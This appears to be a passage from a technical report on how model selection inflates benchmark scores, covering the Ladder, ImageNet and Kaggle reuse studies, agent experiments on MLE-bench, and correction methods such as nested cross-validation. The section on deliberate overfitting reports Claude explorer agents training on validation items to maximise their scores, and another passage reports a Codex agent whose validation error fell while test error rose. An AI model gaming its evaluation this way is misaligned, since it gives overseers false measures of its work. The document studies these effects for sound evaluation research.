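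Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, gave every model the same additional training before testing it. They took 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters and trained each one separately on the training examples from each of 24 benchmarks. For every model and benchmark, they tried the same three learning rates, chose the best checkpoint on validation data, and scored it on test data.

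They then checked whether different benchmarks ranked the models in the same order, using Kendall's τ (tau). This is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ was 0.52 for the models as released and 0.76 after the additional training. If there are no ties, this means average agreement rose from 76% of model pairs to 88%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

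The result suggests that unequal preparation causes much of the disagreement between benchmarks. It may slightly overstate the effect, because Zhang and colleagues excluded six benchmarks that showed anomalies during the additional training, such as a failure to improve more than 20% of the models. Using the same three learning rates also doesn't guarantee that each model got one that suited it. And agreement between benchmarks doesn't prove fairness, since they could all rank the same model too high for the same reason.

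The procedure measures how well a model can do after additional training, which should matter to someone who plans to train it for a particular job. Someone who will use the model as released should care about its current score. Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting both. The additional training is expensive, many newer benchmarks have no training data, and some companies make it hard for outsiders to train their models.

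### Objections to equal budgets

Some researchers object that giving every method the same number of trials favours simple methods. Suppose the baseline has two settings with five possible values each, which makes 25 combinations. Sixteen trials cover 64% of them. A new method with eight such settings has 390,625 combinations, so sixteen trials are very unlikely to find its best one. This can make a good method look bad, but it also reflects a real disadvantage for anyone who can run only sixteen trials.

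Wen and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every optimizer the same stopping rule. The search continues until no single change to the settings helps, so an optimizer with more settings gets more trials. This is better for measuring what each method can ultimately achieve, but worse for deciding which one a team with a fixed budget should use. Neither rule guarantees that selection inflates the method's and the baseline's scores equally.

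Published baselines raise a different problem because they come with tuning from earlier work. Sometimes this tuning gives them an unfair advantage. CarbonGlobe, a benchmark for predicting how much carbon forests store, selected its model's checkpoints on the test set and reported an error of 0.571. Zhong and colleagues reproduced the model using separate validation data and got an error of 0.604. Part of that increase may have come from training on 10% less data, but a new method that selected its checkpoints on validation data would have been at a disadvantage against the published figure. In other cases, the earlier tuning was for different conditions and makes the baseline too weak, as with the AdamW recipe from GPT-3.

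The same applies to the proposed method. Wang and colleagues switched off the part of their harness evolution system that searched for outside harnesses, because it could import ones already adapted to Terminal-Bench. Perez and colleagues advise against reusing hyperparameters that earlier researchers tuned on the same benchmark. The most practical solution is to rerun the baseline under the new study's rules, tune both methods again, and report the published score separately. This can't remove a benchmark's influence on a method's original design, so researchers can only equalise the tuning done after a stated starting point.

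The most serious objection is that no single budget suits both cheap and expensive methods. Suppose it costs \$1 to score a prompt on the validation set and \$200 to train a model and score it. If each method gets sixteen tries, the prompts cost \$16 and the training runs cost \$3,200. If each gets \$200, the team can try 200 prompts but only one training run. Equal tries and equal spending are both reasonable rules, and they could easily produce different winners.

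### Performance at every budget

Researchers can report how well each method does at many tuning budgets instead of picking one. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) proposed plotting the expected score of the best hyperparameter setting found against the number of settings tried. In one of their examples, a simple classifier outperformed a neural network for up to about ten settings, after which the neural network did better.

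A team can draw such a curve from a search it has already run. Suppose it has logged N candidates and ranked them from worst (1) to best (N). If someone draws K of them at random, with repeats allowed, the probability that the candidate with rank i is the best one drawn is

(i/N)^K − ((i − 1)/N)^K

Multiplying each candidate's score by this probability and adding up the results gives the expected best score for K tries. To get the expected held-out score, the team ranks the candidates by their validation scores but multiplies each candidate's probability by its held-out score.

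The word problems show how the order of two methods can reverse. Suppose the plain instructions have an average true accuracy of 60% and are all much alike, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The restating prompts average only 56%, because a clumsy restatement confuses the model, but their standard deviation is 4 points. The team compares prompts on 200 validation problems with a prompt-specific error of 1.9 points, as before. The formulas for the best of K candidates then give these average scores for the winners:

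| Candidates per method | Plain, held-out | Restating, held-out | Plain, selection score | Restating, selection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 56.0% | 60.0% | 56.0% |
| 4 | 60.5% | 59.7% | 62.2% | 60.6% |
| 16 | 60.8% | 62.4% | 63.8% | 63.8% |
| 100 | 61.2% | 65.1% | 65.4% | 67.1% |

The plain instruction is the better choice for a team that tries four prompts of each kind. The two methods are about level at six, and the restating instruction is better at sixteen. A paper that reported results at only one of these budgets would give some readers bad advice.

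The curve should use held-out scores, because selection scores put the reversal in the wrong place. At sixteen candidates, the two prompts' selection scores are tied, but the restating prompt is really 1.6 points better. The tie appears because selection has inflated the plain instruction's score by 3.0 points and the restating prompt's by only 1.4.

A curve of the best validation score so far can also hide a method that is getting worse. In a three-day run on CarbonGlobe, OpenAI's Codex agent reduced the validation error by 37%, while the error on test data ended up 25% higher than the baseline's. (The validation figure is for a blend of many models and the test figure for a single one, so overfitting may not explain the whole difference.)

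Rankings also reverse in real comparisons. In Wen and colleagues' study, Muon was the best optimizer when they trained each model on roughly the amount of data usually recommended for its size. With eight times that amount, the optimizers Soap and Kron overtook it. On Terminal-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.4% of tasks with sequential refinement and 89.9% with harness scaling when it had five attempts and access to the tests. With ten attempts, harness scaling led 94.4% to 93.1%. Wang and colleagues consider these differences too small to distinguish from variation between runs, so this reversal may not be real.

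The horizontal axis can show dollars, tokens or hours instead of candidates, so that cheap and expensive methods fit on the same graph. In the example with \$1 prompts and \$200 training runs, the curve for training would start at \$200. Readers could then see which method is better at their own budget. The graph should count everything that the methods use in different amounts, including failed runs and, if the team has recorded it, the labour of writing prompts.

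The formula for drawing a curve from logged results works only if the candidates are like random draws. It doesn't work for a search such as GEPA, which builds each prompt from earlier successes, or for a person who learns from each attempt. In those cases, the team has to run the search several times at each budget. The team also shouldn't take small-budget results from the middle of a longer run. Wen and colleagues found that the loss curves of different optimizers can cross several times as the learning rate falls towards the end of training, so a method that is behind halfway through may still finish ahead. Even with random draws, the right-hand end of the curve needs a confidence band because it depends on the few best candidates in the log.

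## Why do some heavily reused benchmarks still give reliable results?

The largest inflation described so far came from validation sets of a few dozen items. Some benchmarks are hundreds of times bigger, and researchers have tuned against them for years. Two 2019 studies looked for inflated scores from this reuse and found surprisingly little. This is the best evidence that people overstate the danger of selection leakage. If thousands of people can compete on the same items and their results still hold up on new data, a team that compares sixteen prompts on one validation set would seem to be at little risk.

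Whether that follows depends on how big those benchmarks were and on which of their results held up.

### The worst case for adaptive reuse

Most calculations in earlier sections assumed that all the candidates were written in advance. Real searches usually involve adaptive reuse, in which earlier scores on a set of items shape what researchers try next on the same items. In theory, this can make scores much less reliable than picking the best of a fixed list does.

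*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack. Suppose a test has 200 true-or-false questions with hidden answers, and an attacker who knows nothing about the subject can submit answer sheets and see their scores.

1. The attacker submits 200 sheets of random answers.
2. About half of them score above 50%, and the attacker keeps those. On average, each is right on about 53% of the questions, purely by luck.
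3. For each question, the attacker submits the majority answer among the sheets that remain.

The majority vote combines many small chance gains, so it scores about 71% on average, while the best of the 200 random sheets scores only about 60%. With 1,000 random sheets, the vote reaches about 90% and the best single sheet stays below 62%. On new questions, the attacker would still be right only half the time.

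For a fixed list of k candidates scored on n items, the largest error in any score grows only as roughly √(log k / n). Under the attack, it grows as √(k/n) until the score gets close to 100%.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) started the formal study of this problem in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*. They asked how accurately someone with n items can answer a long series of questions when each question may depend on earlier answers. Reporting plain averages is vulnerable to the attack, but they found more accurate methods that limit what each answer reveals. The error of one practical version grows with about the fifth root of the number of questions, rather than the square root as with plain averages. Later work showed that, under a standard assumption about which computations are hard, no efficient method can stay accurate for many more than n² questions.

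### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt avoided this limit by requiring an accurate score only for the best submission so far, which is all a leaderboard needs. Their algorithm, the Ladder, compares each new submission with the current best. If the new one beats the current best by more than a set margin, the leaderboard shows its score. Otherwise, it shows the old best score again, and the participant learns only that the submission wasn't clearly better.

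In the version meant for practical use, the margin is one standard error of the difference between the two submissions' scores. For two similar prompts in the study with 200 word problems, this margin was about 2.7 points. If the best prompt so far had solved 120 problems, the team would see a new score only when another prompt solved at least 126.

This defeats the attack because most random sheets reveal almost nothing. Each success also raises the score that the next one must beat, so successes soon become rare. Blum and Hardt tested this on 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which determined the leaderboard score. An ordinary leaderboard gave the attacker's final submission a score far above 50%, although it was no better than chance on the other 8,000 labels. With the Ladder, the bias stayed small, even when they adapted the attack to exploit the Ladder.

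"The Ladder: A Reliable Leaderboard for Machine Learning Competitions" proves that the Ladder algorithm's error is at most proportional to the cube root of log(k)/n, where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test items, ignoring a smaller term. This allows an enormous number of submissions, but it isn't much help with a small test set, because halving the error bound takes eight times as many items.

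Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers may be following something like the Ladder without knowing it. If they look at the test set only to check whether their latest model is well ahead of the previous best, they extract little information from it. Researchers who act on every half-point gain don't get this protection.

### New test sets for old benchmarks

By 2019, researchers had been competing on two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for almost a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether their progress was real by building new test sets. They returned to the original image sources, repeated the selection and labelling procedures as closely as they could, and collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. They modelled the new ImageNet test set on the official validation set because most papers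 had both developed and tested their models on it.

Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the models stayed in almost the same order, and the better ones generally lost less. On CIFAR-10, the best model dropped from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a much older method dropped from 85.6% to 73.1%. Each percentage point of improvement on the old images corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new ones for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet.

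If researchers had mainly been fitting their models to the old images, we would expect the later models to have lost the most accuracy, because they came out of more years of tuning on those images.

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. They tested this on ImageNet by changing how they chose images from the same pool, based on how often workers had judged that an image showed its intended object. Accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test set when workers had picked the new images about as often as the original ones, and 2.1 points higher when the new set included only the images picked most often. Although all the images were correctly labelled, this seemingly minor choice moved accuracy by about 14 points.

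This rules out the worst kind of overfitting but not every kind. Recht and colleagues point out that reuse might have caused a drop of about the same number of points for every model, which would leave their ranking unchanged. Separating that drop from the effect of harder images would require a second test set drawn at random from the original pool, and neither benchmark had one.

### A hundred and twenty contests

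Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, usually divides each contest's test items at random into a public part and a private part. Contestants see their public scores throughout the contest and can tune against them, but the private scores stay hidden until the end and decide the winner. The public score therefore serves as a validation score and the private score as a held-out test score.

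*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 classification contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. In the 34 contests scored by accuracy, the two scores were usually very close. The average difference in most contests was within 2 points and was about as likely to be negative as positive. Even among the top 10% of submissions, where overfitting should be worst, the effect was typically less than 1 point.

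Five contests had larger gaps. One had a public test set of only 90 items, two had private test sets of 209 and 100 items, and one had drawn all its data from seven people. In the fifth, the organisers hadn't properly randomised the split. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least about 10,000 test items to protect against adaptive overfitting, though they say a reliable recommendation would need broader evidence.

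The size of the test sets explains much of this result. The contest with the most submissions received 35,247 and had 249,344 public test items. Even if every submission had been an independent, equally good guess, picking the best would have inflated its score by only about 0.4 points. With the same number of submissions, an attacker who pooled random answers to true-or-false questions could have gained about 8 points. The results therefore show that real contestants don't behave like this attacker, but not whether 200 items would have been enough.

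There were also faint signs of overfitting. In three of the four largest contests, public and private scores differed more often than chance would predict, and the gap was widest for the top submissions. These contests had so many test items that even a tiny difference is statistically detectable.

### What fits into 32 tokens

Researchers have proposed several reasons why reusing a benchmark can cause much less overfitting than the worst case. Competing models tend to make the same mistakes, which leaves less room for one to win by luck. Many also come from a fairly narrow family, trained by similar methods on the same data. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested a related explanation, that successful methods are simple enough to describe in a few words, too few to encode the peculiarities of thousands of validation items.

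It is hard to test this on people, because a researcher can't forget what earlier experiments revealed. An AI agent can start again with no memory. Bertran and colleagues gave three jobs to separate instances of Claude Opus, Anthropic's model:

- The **explorer** wrote and trained models, saw each one's validation score, and kept trying to improve it, for up to several hundred rounds.
- The **compressor** read the explorer's records and described the winning approach in at most 64 or 32 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).
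- The **reproducer** received this description and the training data, but no validation data and none of the explorer's code. It had to build the model again.

They used eight datasets. The tasks were predicting income from census records, classifying synthetic gene-expression data, judging the sentiment of film reviews, recognising images in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, removing noise from images, predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, and modelling Wikipedia text. Most of the validation sets had 5,000 to 50,000 items, and the Wikipedia set had 5 million tokens.

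Whenever the explorer set a new validation record, Bertran and colleagues tested whether a reproducer could match it using a short description. With 32-token descriptions, the reproducer came within 5% of the explorer's validation score, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases. The three failures were on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The descriptions were often dense shorthand for the model's size, optimizer and settings. In the text-modelling task, even 16 tokens were enough, but performance dropped sharply at 8, when the description no longer included settings such as the batch size.

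When the reproducers received a blank description, they did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so they weren't simply relying on what Claude already knew.

A relative margin of 5% is quite loose. A reproducer could pass with 89.3% accuracy when the explorer had 94%, so a validation score 3 points too high could go unnoticed. Bertran and colleagues provide better, more direct evidence that the explorers didn't overfit. They also scored their models on separate held-out items, and these scores closely tracked the validation scores on all eight datasets.

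#### Learning only whether the score improved

In a second experiment, the explorer learned only whether each new model had beaten its previous best, instead of seeing the model's validation score. This one-bit feedback resembles the Ladder but has no margin and shows no score.

On all eight datasets, the explorer did at least as well on held-out items with yes-or-no feedback as it had with full scores. These agents seem to have mostly chosen between approaches that differed enough for a yes or no to suffice. A team adjusting the wording of a prompt often chooses between candidates that differ much less.

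#### Deliberate overfitting

Bertran and colleagues then tried to make the method fail. They told the explorers to maximise validation accuracy by any means and gave them the validation items with their labels. For some tasks, they also shrank the validation set, to as few as 200 items for CIFAR-10, or added wrong labels that a model could memorise.

The explorers responded by training on the validation items. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result. In all 38 cases, reproducers with descriptions of up to 128 tokens failed to match the explorer, as the theory predicted. They also failed at 6 of the other 64 checkpoints, where the explorer hadn't overfitted by this measure.

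This tested cheating by training on the answers, which is closer to contamination than to selection leakage. It shows that short descriptions lose a large advantage that depends on having the validation data, but not that they would reveal that a prompt's score is 4 points too high because it was the luckiest of sixteen.

The reproduction test can't work on a short prompt. If the winning candidate is a 30-token instruction, the compressor can copy it word for word, and the reproducer will get the same inflated score on the same validation items. A short prompt limits overfitting only in proportion to the number of those items.

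Hu and Tang's prompt-rewriting loop chooses 20 times among four rewrites and the current instruction. Recording these choices takes at most about 46 bits, less than a tenth of what a 32-token description can hold. With 16 validation items, the choices still inflated the final score by 13 to 20 points.

### How much protection the bound gives

Bertran and colleagues also derived a guarantee for the one-bit experiment, starting from Hoeffding's inequality. For one model chosen without looking at the validation set, the inequality implies that the probability of its validation accuracy differing from its true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2exp(−2nε²), where n is the number of validation items.

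The explorer's final model depends on the validation set only through the yes-or-no answers. If we fix everything else, including the random seeds, each sequence of answers leads to one model. We can therefore count the possible sequences and make the guarantee hold for all the resulting models at once.

Suppose the explorer may make T attempts. The first always counts as an improvement, because there is nothing to beat. The model at the j-th improvement is then determined by which of the other T − 1 attempts were the remaining j − 1 improvements. The number of possibilities, N, is the number of ways to choose j − 1 attempts from T − 1. The largest likely error is

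ε = √(ln(2N/δ) / (2n))

where δ is the allowed probability of failure at that improvement. Bertran and colleagues set T to 50, allowed at most seven improvements, and divided a total failure probability of 5% equally among them, so δ = 0.05/7.

At the first improvement, N = 1 and ln(2N/δ) is about 5.6. With 5,000 items, the error is at most √(5.6/10,000), or about 2.4 percentage points. At the seventh improvement, N is about 14 million, the logarithm is about 22.1, and the error is at most 4.7 points. The table gives the results for other validation sets.

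| Validation items | First improvement | Fourth improvement | Seventh improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | ±0.8 points | ±1.2 points | ±1.5 points |
| 5,000 | ±2.4 | ±3.9 | ±4.7 |
| 200 | ±11.9 | ±19.7 | ±23.5 |
| 30 | ±30.6 | ±50.8 | ±60.7 |

With 5,000 items, the team can be confident that the seventh model is better than the first if its validation score is about 7 points higher. With 200 items, the lead would have to be about 35 points. With the 30 problems of a single AIME, the guarantee is almost useless.

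These figures are upper limits, and the actual inflation is usually much smaller. On the five datasets where the bound applied, validation and held-out accuracy differed by at most 1.9 points. Bertran and colleagues give a tighter formula that roughly halves the limit for models that are about 94% accurate but makes almost no difference for a model that solves 60% of the problems.

The guarantee also depends on very restricted feedback. A team that reads the model's wrong answers on its 200 word problems and rewrites the prompt to fix them learns far more than one bit per attempt, so the bound doesn't cover its result. The team must also fix the numbers of attempts and improvements in advance, and the model must not have seen the validation items during its original training.

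The corresponding guarantee for a 32-token description is even weaker. With 100,000 possible tokens, it allows an error of almost 20 points with 5,000 items and about 98 points with 200. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that it is loose, because it counts every possible string of tokens, most of which are nonsense. The experiments therefore give a plausible reason to be optimistic about simple searches on small language model benchmarks, but they don't provide a useful guarantee.

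### Research agents on MLE-bench

MLE-bench tests whether AI agents can do machine learning by entering them in 75 old Kaggle contests. An agent may try dozens of solutions over a day, then must choose one to submit, usually based on validation scores it has computed itself.

Earlier work suggested that this choice is often wrong. When Toledo and colleagues (2025) instead used an "oracle" that picked the solution with the best test score, the share of runs that won a medal rose by 9 to 13 percentage points, according to *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026). Researchers took such gaps as a sign that the agents were overfitting to their validation data.

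But the oracle also benefits from luck. Suppose an agent produces ten equally good solutions, and each has a 10% chance of scoring high enough on the test set to win a medal. Any choice made without the test scores will win 10% of the time. If the ten results were independent, the oracle would win 65% of the time, because it wins whenever at least one solution scores high enough. Solutions to the same contest make similar mistakes, so the real advantage would be smaller. Still, part of the 9 to 13 points must come from the winner's curse on the test set, and no agent could have gained that part by using its validation data better.

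#### Separating search from selection

AIRA2 is a research agent from Meta that runs several experiments at once and builds new solutions from earlier ones. Hambardzumyan and colleagues designed it partly to find out why such agents seem to overfit. They divided the labelled data in each contest once, at random, and used the same division throughout:

- 80% for training models;
- 10% as a search set, whose scores guide the development of new solutions;
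- 10% as a selection set, which decides the final submission and plays no part in the search.

Neither search nor selection uses the contest's test set. The agent never sees the search set's labels, and a separate program computes the scores. In this report's terms, the search and selection sets are both validation sets, but only the search set is open to adaptive reuse.

The researchers tested the system on 30 contests for up to 72 hours, with three runs per contest. They measured its percentile rank among the human contestants, where 100 is first place. In the ablations, they removed one component at a time. Every version in the table ran Gemini 3.0 Pro.

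| Version | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| One graphics processor instead of eight | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| No building on earlier solutions | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| Agent can't run and debug code within an attempt | 68.6 | 73.7 |
| Agent computes its own validation scores | 56.8 | 56.3 |

Letting the agent compute its own scores lowered performance by 15.0 percentile points after one day and 19.7 after three. The paper's text gives slightly smaller drops of 13.0 and 18.4. This version also stopped improving after the first day, while the complete system kept improving.

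Hambardzumyan and colleagues then checked whether the complete system was overfitting to its search set. The solution with the best search score kept improving on the test set, whereas overfitting would eventually have made its test results worse. Choosing the final solution with the fresh selection set made only a marginal difference. They concluded that noisy evaluation, rather than memorisation of the data, had caused most of the apparent overfitting in earlier work.

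"Noise" here covers several problems. Agents computed their scores on different random splits of the data, so a mediocre solution could win by getting an easy split. Sometimes a bug gave a solution a perfect validation score, and the agent built its later solutions on that faulty one.

When solutions are scored on different splits, a mediocre one can win because its split was easy, which is an example of the winner's curse. If they are all scored on the same split, much of that luck becomes an error they share, which doesn't inflate the winner's score. AIRA2's results are therefore evidence against one cause of inflation, a search that gradually learns the peculiarities of a fixed validation set, but they don't show that choosing the highest score is harmless.

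The ablation also replaced the fixed split, the hidden labels and the external scoring all at once, so we can't tell which of them helped most. Hambardzumyan and colleagues add that genuine overfitting may yet become a problem as agents get more compute.

#### How large the selection gap is now

*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) compares several kinds of search, using the same model (GLM 5.2), hardware and 24-hour limit for each, and measures the selection gap, which is how much worse each did than an oracle would have. Even the complete system had a gap of about 4 percentile points. The table shows the average percentile over 29 contests.

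| Search | Chosen by validation score | Chosen by test score | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long session | 69.3 | 71.2 | 1.9 |
| Always revise the latest solution | 64.7 | 66.9 | 2.2 |
| Always revise the best solution | 66.2 | 69.0 | 2.8 |
| Balance good solutions against neglected ones | 66.9 | 70.9 | 4.0 |
| Start afresh each time | 64.2 | 71.0 | 6.8 |

The one long session won a medal in 59.4% of runs, and an oracle would have raised this to 62.5%. That 3-point gap is much smaller than the earlier 9 to 13 points, but the agents, models and contests also differed, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to better evaluation.

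Brilliantov and colleagues hypothesize, but haven't directly tested, that the gap depends on whether the validation scores are comparable. An agent in one long session tends to reuse the same validation split, while agents that start afresh each design their own and produce scores on different scales. This hypothesis fits AIRA2's findings.

They tried several remedies in shorter, 12-hour runs of independent attempts. Giving all the attempts a common starting solution and validation procedure cut the gap from 5.4 points to 2.0. But the final submissions didn't improve (their average percentile was 61.2, compared with 62.6 before). The gap shrank mainly because the best available solutions were worse. A small selection gap can therefore result from weak candidates as well as from good selection.

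A fixed validation set with hidden labels, similar to AIRA2's, reduced the gap only to 4.5 points, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped. Some of the remaining gap probably comes from the oracle's chance gains on the test set.

The selection gap also differs from inflation because it compares two solutions on the same test set. An agent could pick the best solution every time, and so have no selection gap, but still report a validation score several points too high.

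### A stable ranking and an accurate score

The reassuring and alarming studies conflict less than they seem to, because the same search can badly distort a score on a tiny validation set and have no visible effect on a large benchmark. Suppose a search produces 80 equally good candidates, each with a true accuracy of 60%, and 30% of the error variance is specific to each candidate. The best-of-K formula gives an inflation of about 16 points with 16 validation items and about 0.7 points with 10,000.

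But a benchmark can rank models reliably while overstating their accuracy. On ImageNet, the best model scored 82.9%, almost 11 points higher than it did on a similar set of photographs, yet it was still better than most of its rivals. The ranking stayed largely stable partly because the models differed so much. Their accuracies ranged from about 35% to 83% in the published selection of results, far more than the random error in any score. Near the top, where the differences were small, the first-placed model fell to third and the fourth-placed one rose to first.

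Rankings in Kaggle contests can be unreliable even when every score is accurate to within a fraction of a point. Many contestants finish with nearly identical scores, so small random errors can change their order. Roelofs and colleagues deliberately ignored changes in rank for this reason. Blum and Hardt analysed a photo-quality contest and compared the leader with the other nine submissions in the public top ten. Only two differed significantly from the leader on the 8,400 private items, after correcting for the number of comparisons.

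On a long-running benchmark where each team has tuned its own model on the same images, tuning could plausibly inflate all the scores equally, which would leave the ranking intact. Equal inflation is much less plausible when a paper compares a heavily tuned prompt with a baseline run once and claims a gain of a few points on a few hundred items. ImageNet's stable ranking and Kaggle's accurate scores provide little evidence about whether such a small, uneven comparison is reliable.

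## How can a reported score be corrected for selection?

Even a small set of fresh problems, such as the 64-item audit described earlier, would give the team an unbiased score. But suppose the team can't get any, and must use the same 200 labelled word problems both to choose one of sixteen prompts and to estimate that prompt's accuracy.

An ordinary confidence interval around the winner's score doesn't correct for selection, because it is centred on a number that is too high. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, simulated the choice among 50 equally good candidates on 500 items. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true accuracy in only 49.3% of trials, and every interval that missed was too high.

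### One split

The team can divide its 200 problems at random into two halves, choose the best prompt on one half, and score only that prompt on the other. The resulting score is right on average, provided the second half had no influence on the prompts. If the team read the wrong answers on all 200 problems while writing the prompts, dividing the problems afterward does not meet this condition.

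A split needs fewer evaluations than running every prompt on every problem (1,700 instead of 3,200), but it tends to select a worse prompt and makes that prompt's score less precise. Suppose, as in earlier examples, that the prompts' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 3 points and 30% of the error variance is specific to each prompt. Choosing on 100 problems instead of 200 yields a prompt that is about 0.5 points worse on average, and scoring it on the other 100 raises the standard error from 3.5 points to 4.9. Choosing on 50 and scoring on 150 would reduce the standard error to 4.0, but the prompt would be about 1.2 points worse than one chosen on all 200.

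An unbiased score can also have a larger typical error than a biased one. In this example, the winner's selection score on all 200 problems is about 1.8 points too high on average, but its typical error is about 3.8 points, compared with 4.9 for the split. The split is still better for a published comparison because its errors go in both directions, so they average out over many studies, and a confidence interval can describe them. Inflation in the selection score tends to favour whichever side tried more candidates.

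### Repeated splits

The result of a single split depends on which problems fell into which half. To reduce this effect, the team can split the problems at random ten times, choose the best prompt on one half each time, and average the ten held-out scores. The extra splits need no further model runs once the team has recorded every prompt's result on every problem, which takes all 3,200 evaluations.

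Most of the benefit comes from the first few splits. In a simulation with 500 items, Zhang and colleagues narrowed the confidence interval by 22% by going from one split to five, and by only another 4% by going from five to ten. Further splits add little because they all reuse the same items. If the same prompt won every time, ten splits of the team's 200 problems would give a standard error of about 3.6 points, almost as low as the 3.5 for a fixed prompt scored once on all 200.

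For the same reason, the ten held-out scores aren't independent experiments. A team that divided the scores' standard deviation by √10 would get a standard error of about 1.1 points, less than a third of the correct figure.

Each problem will probably be used to choose a prompt in some splits and to score one in others, so the prompts must have been written without using any of the 200 problems. Different splits may also choose different prompts. The average then measures how well the team does, on average, when it picks the best of these sixteen prompts on 100 problems, not the accuracy of any one prompt.

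### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation repeats the whole tuning process each time, including any training, whereas repeated splits reuse a finished list of candidates. Suppose another team has 100 labelled customer messages and wants to train a small classifier, choosing among four learning rates, A to D.

1. The team divides the messages at random into five outer folds of 20 and sets the first fold aside.
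2. It divides the other 80 messages into two inner folds of 40. For each learning rate, it trains a model on one inner fold and scores it on the other, then swaps them. Each learning rate now has a score on all 80 messages.
3. It takes the learning rate with the highest score, trains a new model on all 80 messages, and scores that model once on the 20 it set aside.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 with each of the other outer folds set aside.

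The results might look like this:

| Fold set aside | Correct out of 80 (A / B / C / D) | Chosen | Correct out of the 20 set aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 / 56 / 55 / 49 | B | 14 |
| 2 | 50 / 54 / 57 / 48 | C | 13 |
| 3 | 53 / 58 / 54 / 50 | B | 14 |
| 4 | 51 / 57 / 55 / 47 | B | 14 |
| 5 | 52 / 54 / 56 / 50 | C | 13 |

The chosen learning rates averaged 71% on the messages used to choose them and 68% on the messages set aside, so the team should report 68%. The team then runs the inner procedure once more on all 100 messages to get a classifier it can use, but never scores that classifier. The 68% is an estimate of how well the procedure works with 80 messages, so it may be slightly low for a classifier trained on 100.

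*Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) illustrates this arrangement of five outer and two inner folds and recommends nested cross-validation for small datasets that can't spare a separate test set. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (2026) used five outer and five inner folds because its researchers had many prediction pipelines to choose from and limited data. Rotating the folds let every observation contribute to the evaluation.

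The main drawback is the compute required. *RobustModelMaker* (2026) gives the number of models to train as outer folds × inner folds × configurations. The example needs 5 × 2 × 4 = 40 models, plus five for the final scores. Using five inner folds and 100 configurations would raise the 40 to 2,500.

Teams that only want to choose a classifier may not need the extra computation of nested cross-validation. *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications* (2018) argues that ordinary single-loop cross-validation is usually good enough for that purpose. The outer loop of nested cross-validation matters when a team plans to report the score.

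#### Using it for prompts

When the model is frozen, there is no training to repeat, but a team can rerun an automatic prompt search. It could set aside 40 of its 200 math word problems, use the search to write and compare sixteen prompts on the other 160, and score the winner on the 40. It would then repeat this with each of the other four sets of 40. A person who writes prompts by hand can't do this properly, because by the second round they have already seen the problems they are supposed to set aside.

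The table compares the costs for the 200 word problems. It assumes, as before, sixteen prompts with a true accuracy of about 60%.

| Method | Problems used to choose | Problems used to score | Evaluations | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report the selection score | 200 | The same 200 | 3,200 | About 3.5 points, plus inflation |
| One split | 100 | 100 | 1,700 | 4.9 |
| Ten splits, fixed prompts | 100 each time | 100 each time | 3,200 | About 3.6 |
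| Nested, five new searches | 160 each time | 40 each time, 200 in all | 13,000 | About 3.5, plus variation between searches |

### The chosen prompt or the search that found it?

A single split estimates the accuracy of the prompt that the team chose on the first half. Nested cross-validation estimates the average accuracy of whatever the search returns. Zhang and colleagues define this second quantity for a search with budget B as

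θ(B) = average accuracy, on new items, of the candidate that the search returns

The average is over samples of labelled items, the search's random choices, and new items. Without a search, the returned candidate is always the same, so the two quantities are equal.

The accuracy of a selected prompt can differ a lot from the average accuracy of the optimizer that found it if the search is unreliable. Suppose a prompt optimizer finds a prompt with 70% accuracy in half of its runs and one with 60% in the rest. Its average is 65%, although no run returns a prompt with that accuracy. A company that plans to use the prompt from a single run needs to know whether it has the 70% prompt or the 60% one. A researcher who recommends the optimizer to others should report the 65%, and ideally how much the runs vary. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) makes the same distinction for biomedical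 classifiers. If researchers choose the settings, input features and decision threshold together, they are evaluating a selection algorithm rather than one classifier specified in advance.

Much of the confusion about corrections comes from mixing up how well the winning configuration performs with how well the tuning method works. Tuning a method once and scoring the winning configuration on fresh items gives a sound estimate for that configuration, but only one observation of how well the method works.

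### SIREN

Rerunning a prompt search five or more times can be expensive. Zhang and colleagues developed SIREN to put a score and a confidence interval on the result of a single completed search. It works as follows:

1. The search runs on its own labelled items. When it has finished, the researchers freeze a shortlist of the candidates it kept.
2. They run every candidate on the shortlist on a separate pool of items.
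3. They divide the pool at random into a half for choosing and a half for scoring. Scores on the first half determine a weight for each candidate, with better candidates getting more. The result for this split is the weighted average of the candidates' scores on the second half.
4. They repeat this ten times and average the results.

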